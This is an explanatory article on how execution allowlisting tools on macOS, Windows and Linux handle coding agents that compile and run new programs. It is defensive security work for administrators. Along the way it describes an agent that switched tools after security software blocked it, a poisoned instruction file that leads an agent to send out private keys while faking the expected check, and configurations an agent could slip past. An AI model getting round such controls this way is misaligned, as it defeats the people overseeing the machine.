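# Execution allowlisting for AI agents that write and run new code

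## What an execution allowlist is and why coding agents conflict with it

An execution allowlist is a set of rules specifying which software a computer may run. The computer blocks everything else. Older texts call it an application whitelist, and Australian government guidance calls the practice application control.

*Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-167, explains allowlisting by contrast with antivirus software. Antivirus software blocks programs already identified as bad and permits the rest, whereas an allowlist permits only programs already identified as good. This principle is called default-deny or, in the federal rule that the guide cites, "deny-all, permit-by-exception". Its great advantage is against malware that nobody has seen before. Antivirus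 software may have no description of the new program to search for, but an allowlist blocks the program because it isn't on the list.

That advantage also causes problems for coding agents. A coding agent is an AI system that edits code, runs commands and reads the results in a loop, with little or no human approval of each step. It continually creates new programs. A default-deny check cannot distinguish a program the agent just compiled from one an intruder just planted, since neither is on the list.

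### The check when a program starts

A program file does nothing until a running process sends the operating system a request to start it, and the allowlist takes effect at that request. For Macs, Apple's *es_event_type_t*, a reference page for developers of security software, lists an event in which a process requests permission to execute another program. The security software then allows or refuses the request.

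North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization* describes the fixed order in which Santa, an open-source allowlisting tool for macOS, checks its rules. Santa looks for a rule about the exact version of the program, then for progressively broader rules, ending with one that covers everything from a given developer team. It applies the first rule that matches. If none does, Santa checks a few general conditions, such as patterns in the file's location, and then falls back on the mode the administrator chose. Lockdown mode blocks unknown programs. Santa stores its decision so the same file starts faster next time.

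Windows has a built-in equivalent, App Control for Business. According to Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues*, rules that deny a file take precedence over everything else, followed by rules that allow it. If no rule applies, App Control can still allow files that a trusted installer put on the machine or that a Microsoft cloud service rates as reputable, if the administrator has turned on those options. It blocks all other files without needing a rule against each one, which is called default-deny.

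### What a rule can match

Allowlist rules can check different properties of a file. One is its digest, a short fingerprint that a function such as SHA-256 computes from the file's contents and that changes if any byte changes. Another is its digital signature, which lets anyone check which key holder signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. A rule can also check the file's location, its reputation, or which tool put it there. Each property proves something different about the file, and those that are easier to maintain tend to prove less.

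| A rule matches | What a match proves | Upkeep | A program compiled a minute ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest | The file is, byte for byte, one that somebody approved | Heavy: a new entry for every release or patch, and removal of entries for old versions with known flaws | No match, unless the build happens to repeat approved bytes exactly |
| Signer | A known key holder vouched for the file, and it has not changed since | Light: a new entry for a new publisher or a new key, though old flawed versions still run | A match only if something signs every build |
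| File path | The file is in an approved folder | Light for the list, but somebody must police who can write to the folder | A match if the agent can write there, in which case the folder proves very little |
| Reputation | An outside service rates the file or its publisher as probably safe | Little, but the decision depends on the outside service | No history to rate |
| Origin | A trusted installer, updater or other tool put the file on the machine | Light, but a compromise of the trusted tool compromises the list | A match if the build tool counts as trusted |

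Sedgewick and colleagues call the file path "a very weak attribute" on its own, because any file placed in an allowed folder may run. They prefer to use signatures and digests together, but acknowledge that this can be a serious burden to maintain. Microsoft's *Select the types of rules to create* likewise says that the administrator must update a digest rule for each new version of the file.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, is stricter about what counts as application control. It accepts rules based on digests, publisher certificates that combine the publisher's name with the product's, and paths whose permissions prevent unauthorised changes. It rejects file names and package names because they are easy to change. It also doesn't count checking a program's reputation with a cloud service as application control. Microsoft's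 position is closer to this than it appears, because Microsoft offers reputation as part of its allowlist but advises administrators to avoid relying on it for important applications.

ASD does not list a file's origin among its suitable methods for allowlisting, yet its advice for Linux recommends fapolicyd, a tool that can trust a file because the system's package manager installed it. Whether origin is an acceptable basis for trust matters for coding agents because a compiler rule, which trusts whatever an approved compiler writes on the same machine, also relies on origin.

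### One agent session, file by file

Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a rounding error in a small billing program written in C. Even this job produces several artifacts, which are files that come from writing or building software.

1. The agent edits one line of source code. The new artifact is the changed source file. Nothing has tried to start, so the allowlist plays no part.
2. The agent runs the compiler, which is on the list and starts normally. The new artifacts are some intermediate files and a billing program that has never existed before.
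3. The agent compiles and runs the tests. The new artifact is a test program, which in turn starts the new billing program. A strict list refuses both.
4. With the tests allowed to run, one fails, and the agent installs a published library for decimal arithmetic. The new artifacts are the package's files, plus anything that its installation steps build locally.
5. The agent writes a twenty-line Python script to compare old invoices with new ones, runs it once and deletes it. The new artifact is the script.

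Then the agent edits the source again, and most of the sequence repeats.

The allowlist stops the tests, even though running them is the reason for having an agent that can run code at all. It may well let the Python script through, although the script is just as new, because the list includes Python itself, the interpreter that reads the script's text and runs its instructions. Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* describes this gap for one Linux mechanism. The kernel checks a compiled program as it starts, but it treats a script passed to an interpreter as a text file to be read, unless the interpreter requests a check. ASD's rules do require application control to restrict scripts, so the difficulty is enforcing them.

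Unlike the agent's other new files, the package is new only to this machine. Other people published it earlier, so somebody could have examined and approved it before the agent asked for it. A conventional allowlist is most useful when the agent installs such a package.

If an organisation accepts the refusals, its agent can still suggest changes but cannot run the build to find out whether they work. In the thread *Agentic Coding and Privacy* on Apple's forum, a user of Xcode, Apple's programming environment, wondered whether the phrase "arbitrary code execution" in a privacy statement meant a backdoor. A developer tools engineer at Apple replied that an agent writes code into the project and then runs tests on it: "This is code execution, and you did not write that code." The engineer added that anyone who blocks every command-line tool will lose much of what makes these agents useful.

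### Why yesterday's list cannot contain today's build

The edit in the first step can be as small as one character. Take a file whose entire content is the character 1, and then replace that character with 2. The SHA-256 digests of the two files begin:

```
content "1":  6b86b273ff34fce1...
content "2":  d4735e3a265e16ee...
```

Nothing about the first digest helps anyone to predict the second. Compiled programs behave the same way, and a Santa rule based on a file's SHA-256 digest stops matching after any alteration to the file. If the agent changes a constant in the billing program from 1 to 2, and the program uses that constant, the compiler writes different bytes and the result has a digest that nobody could have entered in a list the day before. (An edit to a comment may leave the compiled bytes alone. On the other hand, some build tools write the time into their output, so that even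 unchanged source gives a new digest.)

An allowlist check shows whether someone has already approved a program, but a coding agent's job is to write new programs. A check against a list of digests will therefore always reject them, and the rejection gives no information about whether a program is good or harmful.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system hardening* (2026) call for organisations to validate their allowlist rules at least once a year, but even a list revised every hour would lack the newest programs from an agent that builds every few minutes.

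Sedgewick and colleagues describe another option, a prompting mode in which the user or an administrator accepts or rejects each file that is not on any list. For an agent's builds, that person would have to judge one unreadable compiled file after another, and most people would probably soon start clicking "accept".

The remaining option is to approve a folder, a signing key or a compiler instead of each file. This lets the agent work, but the approval comes before the program exists and covers everything the agent will ever put in that folder, sign with that key or build with that compiler. The allowlist still controls how programs get onto the machine, but it no longer records that anyone examined them.

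The NIST guide says allowlisting is more practical on centrally managed machines with "a consistent application workload", such as a kiosk that runs one web browser. It describes allowlisting as infeasible for many smartphones, largely because people want to pick up a wide variety of new apps quickly. Industrial control systems, which the guide classes as difficult for other reasons, can sometimes be easier because each machine runs only a few programs. A coding agent's machine is a much harder case than a smartphone, because the agent runs code it has just written, while a phone app is finished by its publisher before the user tries to install it.

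### Three dangers that a policy may have in view

How much the conflict matters depends on what the organisation wants the allowlist to prevent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) cover malicious code from outside, hostile text that steers an agent, and damage an agent does without any attacker. People often discuss these together as "agent security", but an allowlist performs very differently against each.

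Allowlists developed as a defence against malicious code from outside. A library or tool that an agent downloads may carry harmful content, or a weakness that its author planted for later use. Sedgewick and colleagues judge that allowlisting can be significantly more effective than conventional antivirus software against unknown malware, and this judgement also holds for agents when the file comes from elsewhere. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) extends the same idea to libraries. It includes a new rule that developers pin the components their software depends on to approved versions, which is effectively an allowlist.

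Agents can also be attacked through the text they read. Web pages, emails and documents that an agent reads as part of its job may contain hostile instructions that the AI model treats as legitimate, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that cleaning up and marking off such content reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. An allowlist helps only if the hostile instructions involve starting an unapproved program. A hijacked agent can do a great deal of harm with approved programs alone, such as the ordinary tools for copying files and sending them over a network.

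The remaining danger is that an agent causes damage without any attacker involved. It may misread its task and delete the wrong folder, or get around an obstacle that its owner meant it to respect. ASD calls this weakness excessive agency, which covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever the cause. An allowlist is poorly suited to preventing such damage because the program that deletes the folder is again probably an approved one, and the fault lies in how the agent uses it.

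The September 2026 rules for agents therefore contain little about which programs may start. Under these rules, organisations should give an agent only the tools and permissions its purpose requires, limit each tool to what both the user and the task allow, and log every use of a tool. A sandbox is based on similar reasoning. It is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what any program inside can read, write or contact, without having to recognise the program.

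### How official guidance has treated human developers

Human programmers also compile and run programs that nobody has approved, so the conflict predates coding agents. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has long addressed it by restricting where this work happens. Its rule ISM-1419 confines the development and modification of software to development environments, and *Software development fundamentals*, an earlier edition of ASD's guidance, dates the rule's wording to September 2018. A companion rule separates development, testing, staging and production environments from one another. The stated aim is to make it less likely that faulty or malicious content gets into production. Developers can experiment within the development environment without anyone judging each build, and checking focuses on what leaves it.

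The 2026 edition extends this to agents in one sentence, which says that references to software developers "apply to humans and AI". That seems sound for production systems, because the boundary works the same way whoever wrote the code. The boundary does less to protect the development environment, where the agent may have access to source code, passwords and a network connection.

The Australian rules also require application control inside that environment. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) grades organisations at rising maturity levels on its Essential Eight, a baseline of eight protective measures. According to ASD's template *Application control*, even the lowest level covers user profiles and temporary folders on workstations, where developers and agents commonly write their builds. ASD exempts users only through a local administrator account or a "break glass" account kept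 for emergencies. An administrator account would be a poor way to let an agent run its tests.

In the September 2026 revision, ASD changed "users" to "human users" in a number of rules, including those that stop unprivileged users from using script engines such as PowerShell and from installing unapproved applications. The rule against exemptions from application control still says "users". Read literally, the rules allow an agent's account to start PowerShell but not the program it has just compiled. ASD may not have intended that result, but an assessor working from the text would have to deal with it.

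The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model FAQ* allows an organisation to use compensating controls in place of a specific requirement if it can demonstrate that they give an equivalent level of protection. If an organisation omits application control and only records that it accepts the risk, it scores Maturity Level Zero, both for that measure and overall. A team that wants to let agents run their own builds therefore has to show an assessor which controls replace the allowlist on those machines, and why they protect the machines as well as the allowlist would.

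## Recording what the agent runs before writing rules

A team that has to justify its controls to an assessor needs to know which programs its agent runs, and a single request can lead the agent to start dozens. To find out, the team can run an allowlisting tool in its logging-only mode, which checks each program as it starts and records those it does not recognise, but lets them run. Santa calls this monitor mode, and App Control calls it audit mode. The design-software company Figma began its staged rollout of Santa in monitor mode.

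Unrecognised programs run freely during recording, so this mode gives little protection. It therefore makes sense to record on a machine that holds no production passwords or customer data. The log also doesn't show whether the programs that ran were safe, so a team that turns a week's log straight into rules approves anything harmful that ran that week.

### What the log should contain

The agent's own software usually keeps a log too, but that log can miss a lot. *AgentSpy* (2026), a paper on making agent behaviour observable, gives an example in which a poisoned instruction file leads an agent to run a malicious script. The script sends private keys off the machine and then performs the check the user expected. The agent's log shows one successful tool call (a request by the AI model to run a command or use some other tool). Only the operating system's log shows what the script did.

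The agent's log is still a good starting point for command rules, which concern the wording of command lines. An execution allowlist acts when programs start, so its rules need the operating system's record, with at least these fields:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Digest of the program, and of any script it runs | Separates new software from repeats |
| Signer | Shows how many programs a single signer rule could cover |
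| Parent process | Shows what started the program, such as a test runner or a person's own terminal |
| Writer of the file | Shows whether a compiler, a package installer or the agent itself created the file |
| Agent session | Ties the execution to one task, and shows whether the file is older than that task |

Some of these take extra work to collect. A program-start event does not normally include who wrote the file, so the logger also has to watch file creation and record the writer. An interpreter's digest is the same whichever script it runs, so the script needs its own digest. If the agent passes a program to Python as text without saving it, there is no file to hash, and the logger has to capture the text. Command lines are worth keeping for the same reason, but they sometimes contain passwords, in which case the log needs protection.

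The logger can fill in the session field by following the chain of parent processes back to the agent. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a Linux monitoring tool that builds a tree of processes from program-start events and discards events from outside the agent's part of the tree. *AgentSpy* records only the agent's own user account and the processes beneath it. A separate account is probably the simplest arrangement on a laptop, where a person and an agent may be running the same tools at the same time.

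The slowdown from recording seems tolerable. *AgentLoupe* (2026) reports that a kernel-level tracing tool lengthened three Claude Code tasks by 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%, averaged over five runs each on one four-core machine. A company's allowlisting tool may slow tasks by more or less than that.

### Sorting executions into five classes

With those fields, a team can sort every execution by where its code came from:

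- Fixed tools were on the machine before the session began. Examples are the version-control program git, the compiler and the commands for listing and copying files.
- Interpreters running scripts are programs such as Python or a shell carrying out a script that someone has saved in the project.
- Installed packages are programs that a package installer fetched from elsewhere.
- Compiled outputs are programs that a compiler wrote on this machine, including test programs.
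- Throwaway probes are short pieces of code that the agent writes to find something out, runs, and does not keep.

Some executions fit more than one class. When a test runner installed last month loads a test that the agent wrote a minute ago, the runner is a package and the test is a script. A workable convention is to classify each execution by its newest code, because nobody has examined that code. In the earlier billing example, running the compiler counts as a fixed tool, running the test program as a compiled output, and running the twenty-line script that compared invoices as a throwaway probe.

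### What researchers have measured

Researchers have mostly counted command lines or tool calls instead of program starts, and one command line can start many programs. Their categories also differ from the five classes. The counts still give a rough idea of what to expect.

*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of commands. It draws on 15,389 recorded runs in which one AI model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on tasks adapted from Stack Overflow questions. Among 153,496 commands that changed something or ran code, 33.7% wrote files, 21.2% ran Python, 11.6% used Git, and 19.3% created, copied or deleted files or changed their permissions.

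The agent wrote files with `cat` and `echo`, which are fixed tools or part of the shell, so the large share for file writing matters less to an allowlist than it may appear. The resulting file may matter more if something later runs it. Yang and colleagues also counted 138,488 commands that only viewed information, such as listing a folder. Including those lowers Python's share to about 11% and makes the share for fixed tools even larger.

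A list of fixed tools can still get long. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) found more than 720 different Linux commands in 11,255 agent runs, counting only the first command in each entry. Its tasks deliberately span many technical fields, from databases to network security, so one company's agent would probably need far fewer commands.

Yang and colleagues gave their agent only a terminal, which inflates the use of shell commands. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) show how much the setup matters in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*. They used a rule-based program to classify each action in 143,209 runs by 117 models on a benchmark of real software repairs. In a generic terminal setup, Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with a dedicated editing tool and most of the rest through shell commands or scripts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, the same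 model made 92.4% of its edits with the dedicated tool. GPT-5.5 made 69.0% of its edits through Python scripts in the generic setup and 54.6% in OpenAI's Codex.

A log describes one combination of model and agent software, so a team that changes either should record again. Even a settings change can matter. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 31.3 actions per task at its lowest reasoning effort and 54.4 at the highest level tested. These figures carry some measurement error because the classifier that labeled the actions agreed with a panel of six AI models on the main type of action in only 82.4% of a 500-action sample, and no human checked the labels.

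Throwaway probes are harder to measure because they leave no file behind. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) analyzed 29,260 recorded sessions of agents working for its author on a laptop and two servers between February and October 2026. Of 1.36 million lines of code the agents wrote, 25.8% were in programs they passed straight to an interpreter and never saved. The share of executions may differ, because probes vary widely in length.

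The true share of throwaway code may be higher, because Monperrus counted any code written to a file as kept. The invoice script from the billing example would count as kept even though the agent deleted it minutes later. The sample is also limited to one researcher's prototypes, mostly in Python, so a team working in another language could see a different pattern.

Agents also run the same tests repeatedly. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on 144 software-repair tasks with two models. The agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of tasks with one model and 97% with the other. If the agent changes a compiled program between runs, the program's digest changes even though the test command stays the same. A log that kept only command lines would not record these changes, but an allowlist that checks digests would treat each new version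 as an unknown program.

### Why a benchmark container differs from a company laptop

Most of these figures come from benchmark containers, which are isolated environments that researchers prepare for a single task. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, each container came from a ready-made image of 2.9 to 17.3 gigabytes. Such an image can already hold much of the software a task needs, which would make package installation look rarer than it is in ordinary work. Containers also lack colleagues sharing the machine, browsers with saved passwords and a company network. For an allowlist on laptops, benchmark figures are more useful for deciding what to look for than for predicting how often it will occur.

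*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is one of two collections drawn from everyday use. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers of public projects who agreed to share their logs. Shell commands made up more than 45% of about two million tool calls. Only 5.9% of the calls were categorized as building and running code, and that category mixes Python, compilers and package installers, so it can't be used to separate the five classes. The volunteers are early adopters of one logging tool, and that tool's own project supplied about 16% of the sessions. The data include no private company code.

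*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions from the daily work of 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex. Half the sessions had 25 tool calls or fewer, but the average was 101 and the busiest 1% had more than 1,400. A short recording period could easily miss the sessions that produce most of the log. The period should probably include at least one long task and one update to the project's packages, however many days that takes.

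There is less evidence from company machines. *When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security company Sophos, reports seven days of Windows data from June 2026 on coding-agent activity that triggered Sophos's detection rules. Counted by the number of machines affected, 56.2% of the hits on blocking rules concerned credential access (attempts to get at stored passwords or similar secrets), and 28.8% concerned execution. In one case, a browser-automation add-on for an agent was decrypting saved browser data, which Sophos judged almost certainly benign but still thought right to block.

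An allowlist would have done little in that case, because the decrypting was done by PowerShell, which comes with Windows. The hits from a set of rules that Sophos labels "Disrupt" are more relevant to allowlists. They made up 4.1% of the blocking hits. Every one that Sophos analysts examined involved a program with a low reputation score, and none of the programs appeared malicious. Sophos does not report where the programs came from, but freshly compiled programs would fit the description.

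Sophos also describes an agent that tried to download the ordinary Python installer. When the security software blocked one built-in Windows tool, the agent tried variations and then switched to another tool. Logging-only mode cannot reveal these workarounds because it blocks nothing. Once a team starts enforcing its rules, the agent is likely to run commands that never appeared in the log.

These figures come from one vendor, Sophos, reporting on its own product, and it calls them "a first-pass, short signal dump". The percentages describe only the alarms. Without the total number of executions or machines, readers cannot tell from them how often an agent does something alarming.

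### A hypothetical day's log

Suppose a developer's agent works on the billing program for a day and the log shows 500 executions. The numbers in this example are invented, but 500 is plausible for four or five sessions of the average length that Zhu and colleagues found. A "distinct item" is a program file or script text that differs from every other one in the log.

| Class | Executions | Distinct items |
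|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed tools | 300 | 40 |
| Interpreters running saved scripts | 70 | 20 |
| Installed packages | 30 | 6 |
| Compiled outputs | 60 | 48 |
| Throwaway probes | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 500 | 154 |

In this comparison, the allowlist checks scripts as well as programs and prompts a person once for each distinct item that no rule covers. All 40 fixed tools were in yesterday's log and sit in folders the agent cannot write to. Approved publishers signed 34 of them, which account for 280 executions. Everything else is unsigned. The packages are new today. The comparison leaves out reputation rules because they depend on an outside service's ratings, which the log does not contain.

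| Only rule in force | Executions covered | Requests for approval left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Digests from yesterday's log | 300 | 114 |
| Approved signers | 280 | 120 |
| Protected folders | 300 | 114 |
| Origin: trusted package installer | 30 | 148 |
| Origin: compiler rule | 60 | 106 |

The digest rules cover 60% of the executions but still leave 114 approval requests, or about one every four minutes in an eight-hour day. Most of the answers couldn't be reused the next day. Fixed tools make up most of the executions but only about a quarter of the distinct items, so a team that judges its rules by the percentage of executions covered will underestimate how often the rules interrupt people.

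The digest rules and both origin rules together cover 390 executions. The remaining 110 are scripts and probes, which produce 60 requests, or one every eight minutes. An allowlist that checks only the interpreter, not the script, eliminates those 60 requests but lets all 110 scripts and probes run unexamined.

Among the rules that cover new files, the compiler rule removes the most requests, 48, although nobody has looked at any of those programs.

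## Allowing programs built on the same machine

Santa offers a compiler rule on macOS. App Control on Windows and fapolicyd on Linux have no exact equivalent, so administrators use trusted installers, approved folders, signing keys or reputation services instead. Each gives little protection if the agent controls what the administrator has chosen to trust.

### How Santa approves a new build

Santa's compiler rule works like an ordinary allow rule, except that Santa also watches which files the approved tool writes. For the billing program, the steps are:

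1. The administrator turns on transitive allowlisting, Santa's name for the feature, and adds a compiler rule for the tool that writes the finished program.
2. The agent starts a build. The tool matches its rule, so Santa lets it run.
3. The tool writes the billing program. When it closes or renames the file, Santa reads the file to see whether it is in Mach-O, the format macOS uses for compiled programs.
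4. If so, Santa creates an allow rule for the new program. The rule applies only on this machine and lasts six months.
5. The agent starts the billing program. Santa finds the new rule and lets the program run.

After the next edit, the compiler produces a program with different bytes, and Santa creates another rule. The old rule stays in force until its six months are up. At the hypothetical log's rate of 48 new programs per working day, a machine would accumulate about 6,200 of these rules before the oldest expired. Most would cover test programs that the agent had long since replaced, but any copies still on the disk could run.

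A build often uses several tools. On a Mac, the linker `ld` joins compiled pieces into one program, `lipo` can combine versions for different processors, and `codesign` adds a signature. North Pole Security's *Transitive Allowlisting* says the rule should cover whichever tool writes to the program last. Any later change would give the file a new digest, which a rule for the earlier version might not match. For Xcode projects, the last tool can be any of these three, depending on the project's settings.

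Approving `codesign` is the riskiest choice because the tool can sign programs built elsewhere. North Pole Security warns that a compiler rule for `codesign` could allow anyone to re-sign and run any program. Santa would then treat a downloaded program as locally built.

Administrators can reduce this risk by adding conditions to compiler rules. North Pole Security's *The Complete Guide to CEL in Santa Rules* explains how to write them in CEL (Common Expression Language). Without a condition, even asking the widely used compiler `clang` for its version number counts as a compilation under its compiler rule. A condition can limit the rule to commands that ask for an output file, to certain working folders, or to builds started by Xcode or another programming environment. The guide recommends limiting the rule for `codesign` to builds started by such an environment.

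These conditions prevent accidents better than they restrain an agent, because the agent chooses its own command-line arguments and working folder and can start a build through Xcode's command-line tool as a developer would.

### When rules conflict

Santa checks its rules from most to least specific, and checks blocked and allowed folders only after those rules. The rules it creates for new builds identify each build by digest or signing identity, so Santa checks them early. If an administrator blocks a temporary folder, for example, a program compiled there can still run because Santa finds the program's local rule before checking the folder. To override that rule reliably, the administrator would have to block the exact build, whose digest nobody knows in advance.

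These rules don't cover some compiled code. According to North Pole Security's list of Santa's limitations, Santa only blocks execution. If an agent compiles a library and an approved program loads it, no new program starts, so Santa doesn't check the library.

### Different rules for an agent's session

Since version 2026.9, Santa can label a coding agent's process and everything that process starts. The feature requires Workshop, North Pole Security's commercial management service. An administrator adds the labels through the rule that allows the agent itself to run. North Pole Security gives this example for Claude Code:

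```
add_annotation(['claude-code-{session}', 'claude-code'], ALLOWLIST)
```

Each run of Claude Code then carries two labels. The plain label, `claude-code`, is the same every time, so other rules can test for it. In the other label, Santa replaces `{session}` with an ID for that run, which lets a team group executions by session. By default, all descendant processes inherit both labels.

A rule for the linker could use the plain label like this:

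```
has_annotation('claude-code') ? ALLOWLIST : ALLOWLIST_COMPILER
```

This rule lets both the developer and the agent run the linker, but Santa approves the linker's output only if the build started outside Claude Code. The developer can therefore run their own new builds, while the agent can compile programs but doesn't automatically get permission to run them. Swapping the rule's two results would make Santa approve only the output of builds started inside Claude Code.

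The separation is incomplete because the condition applies to the linker and not to the program it writes. Santa's rule for the new program has no condition, so anyone on that machine can run the program. An agent can therefore run whatever the developer has compiled. If the two results are swapped, a program the agent builds will also run from the developer's terminal, for up to six months.

Workshop's fallback rules have a similar gap. An administrator could use one to require a fingerprint for any unknown program in a labelled session, but fallback rules apply only when no specific rule matches, so a build that already has a local rule would never trigger the fallback. Without a compiler rule, the fallback would catch every build but would also interrupt the developer each time. Santa can remember a fingerprint approval for a set number of minutes, but only for the same program.

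Labels also depend on the chain of processes. An older feature lets rules check a program's parent processes, but it can miss background services because macOS sometimes detaches them from the session that launched them. Similarly, a service that macOS starts separately would probably lack the agent's labels.

### Trusted installers on Windows

App Control's closest match to a compiler rule is its managed installer option, which Microsoft intends for software distribution tools such as Intune. According to Microsoft's *Automatically allow apps deployed by a managed installer*, the administrator designates an installer, and Windows monitors its process and any child processes and tags every file they write. If the policy trusts managed installers, App Control lets a tagged file run unless a rule denies it. Windows tags only the apps that Intune deploys after the administrator turns the option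 on.

Suppose a company uses Intune to install a compiler on a developer's machine. The compiler has the tag and can run. A week later the agent uses it to build the billing program, and App Control blocks the new program. Microsoft's *Managed installer and ISG technical reference and troubleshooting guide* explains that Windows gives a separate tag, "child of child", to files that an installed program creates after the installer has finished. These files need another rule before they can run.

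An administrator could designate the build tool as a managed installer. Microsoft says this may be possible for some programs that generate other programs and immediately run them, but calls for a review first. The designation would be broader than Santa's compiler rule, which covers only files that the approved tool writes, because it also extends trust to the tool's child processes. If someone designated the agent's own program, Windows would tag whatever the agent or its child processes downloaded, and would no longer distinguish programs the agent built from those it downloaded.

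Microsoft also warns that if a managed installer runs with an ordinary user's privileges, that user, or malware in the same account, may be able to get around the policy. Compilers on developers' machines usually run with those privileges. If an installer launches the new app as its last step, Windows may also keep tagging files throughout the app's first run. If that app were a coding agent, everything it built in its first session could be tagged.

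### Reputation services and local signatures

Smart App Control is a Windows 11 feature that automatically determines which code to trust, so administrators have no list to maintain. The blog post *Smart App Control* (text/plain, 2026), by a Microsoft Defender employee, describes how it checks programs, scripts and the libraries that programs load. If a code file has no signature, Windows looks it up in Microsoft's cloud reputation service and blocks it unless the service identifies it as trustworthy.

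A newly compiled program has no reputation. Masilamani (2026), in *Smart App Control blocks WinForms / WPF sample applications from running*, reported that Microsoft's Visual Studio built sample applications successfully but Windows then blocked them from running. A forum moderator replied that Visual Studio usually has no setting to override this, and suggested signing the build with a trusted certificate or testing it on a physical or virtual machine where Smart App Control does not block programs.

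A certificate that the developer created locally won't work. text/plain explains that the signature must lead back to a public certificate authority in Microsoft's programme, even if the machine's administrator has chosen to trust another one. App Control, by contrast, lets an organisation write a policy that trusts its own certificate. The policy then allows programs signed by anyone who can use the signing key. If the agent can sign without approval, the signature proves little more than that the agent built or obtained the file.

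On a Mac, Santa's rules for a signing identity or developer team do not match programs signed with a development certificate, so an administrator has to use a certificate or digest rule instead. Santa doesn't check whether a certificate has expired or been revoked, so if a key leaks, the administrator must remove or change the rule.

Microsoft's *Smart App Control Frequently Asked Questions* says that Windows turns Smart App Control off automatically if it detects that someone regularly does work the feature would disrupt, such as software development. Before an update in April 2026, anyone who turned it off could not turn it back on through the settings. A developer can now turn it off for a build session and back on afterwards, but during that session the machine also loses the feature's protection against unknown programs from elsewhere.

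App Control can consult the same reputation service. Microsoft says an installer with a good reputation passes it on to the files it writes. Microsoft does not say the same of compilers, and it lists programs created at run time among those the service may fail to recognise. The service updates its analysis every 24 hours, so an agent that rebuilds every few minutes would replace most of its programs before the next update.

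### Approved folders

The simplest way to allow builds on any of these systems is a rule that allows the compiler's output folder, but App Control has a safeguard against this. It checks whether only administrators can write to the folder and silently ignores the rule if other users can, according to mranv, a blog on Windows administration. JamesY650 (2024) describes this problem in *WDAC allow rule not working for non program or windows directories*, where a rule appeared to work for the main users folder but not for the folders inside it. Turning the check off solved the problem.

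An agent working in a developer's account needs to write to its build folder, so a path rule for that folder will have no effect while App Control's check for user-writable folders is on. Turning off the check would let path rules take effect in every folder that ordinary users can write to, not just this one. It would be safer to have a separate account run the compiler and write the results to a folder that the agent can read but not change. The agent would still control the source code, but it could not simply save a downloaded program in the approved folder.

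### Linux

fapolicyd's trust in programs from the system's package manager, which Red Hat's *Blocking and allowing applications by using fapolicyd* describes, does not extend to a new build or even to a copy of a trusted program. In Red Hat's *Adding custom allow and deny rules for fapolicyd*, an administrator copies the standard `ls` program to a temporary folder. The copy contains the same bytes as the original, yet fapolicyd refuses to run it.

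Red Hat shows how to allow the copy by its exact path, its folder or its digest. For a coding agent, a digest rule would stop working once the program changed. A folder rule would keep working but would also allow anything else the agent put there. Red Hat's examples apply only when the bash shell starts the program, so the same program could still be blocked if a test runner started it directly.

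According to Debian's *fapolicyd.rules* manual page, a rule can also match the user, login session or parent of the process making the request, and the path, type, digest or trusted status of the file. None of these identifies the tool that wrote the file, so fapolicyd can't express a rule that allows only files written by a compiler.

A reasonable substitute is to give the agent its own user account and allow that account to run programs from one build folder. The fapolicyd project's introduction, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *File Access Policy Daemon*, describes a similar rule for a group of trusted users who need to run programs from their home directories. fapolicyd applies the first rule that matches, so the exception has to come before the general deny rule. Other accounts still couldn't run the agent's builds, a separation that Santa's local rules don't provide.

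The default fapolicyd policy also requires libraries to be trusted, so the agent may need an exception for them too. Excluding the build folder from monitoring would not remove the need for exceptions, because fapolicyd excludes only file systems where Linux already forbids direct execution, and the new programs would not run there.

Linux also has IMA appraisal, a part of the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture that checks a file against a digest or signature stored alongside it. If the policy accepts digests, the kernel can update the digest when a program writes to the file, so a new build may pass without anyone approving it. Digests are useful for detecting changes made while the system was not running, but they do little to control an agent. If the policy requires a signature, a new build fails until somebody signs it, so the administrator has to decide whether the agent may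 use the signing key, as with signer rules on Windows.

### What a refusal looks like in the logs

If a new build won't start, the agent may see only a short error message and try another command. The reason is usually clearer in the system's logs, although they vary in how much they record by default.

Microsoft's *Understanding App Control events* lists the main events for Windows. Event 3077 means that App Control blocked a file, while event 3076 means that it would have blocked the file if the policy were enforced. A related event, 3089, describes the file's signatures. Smart App Control also uses 3076 and 3077, but according to Microsoft's *Test your app's signature with Smart App Control*, its evaluation mode logs would-be blocks only if someone installs an audit policy.

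| Basis for allowing a build | Who or what the administrator trusts | How a new build can fail | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa compiler rule | The build tool and anyone who can run it | The program starts before Santa has created its rule | An unknown program that Lockdown mode blocked |
| Managed installer | The installer and its child processes | An installed compiler writes the program after the installer has finished | Event 3077, with event 3092 reporting no managed installer authorisation |
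| App Control path rule | Anyone who can write to the folder | Ordinary users can write to the folder, so Windows ignores the rule | Event 3077, even though the path seems to match |
| Local signature | Anyone who can use the key | Smart App Control does not accept the certificate authority | Event 3077, with event 3089 listing a signature |
| Reputation | Microsoft's cloud service | The service does not recognise the file | Event 3077; for an unsigned file, event 3089 gives a signature count of zero |
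| fapolicyd rule | The package manager, or whoever can write to an approved folder | The file is untrusted and no exception matches | A denied request with `trust=0`, if the log format includes trust |

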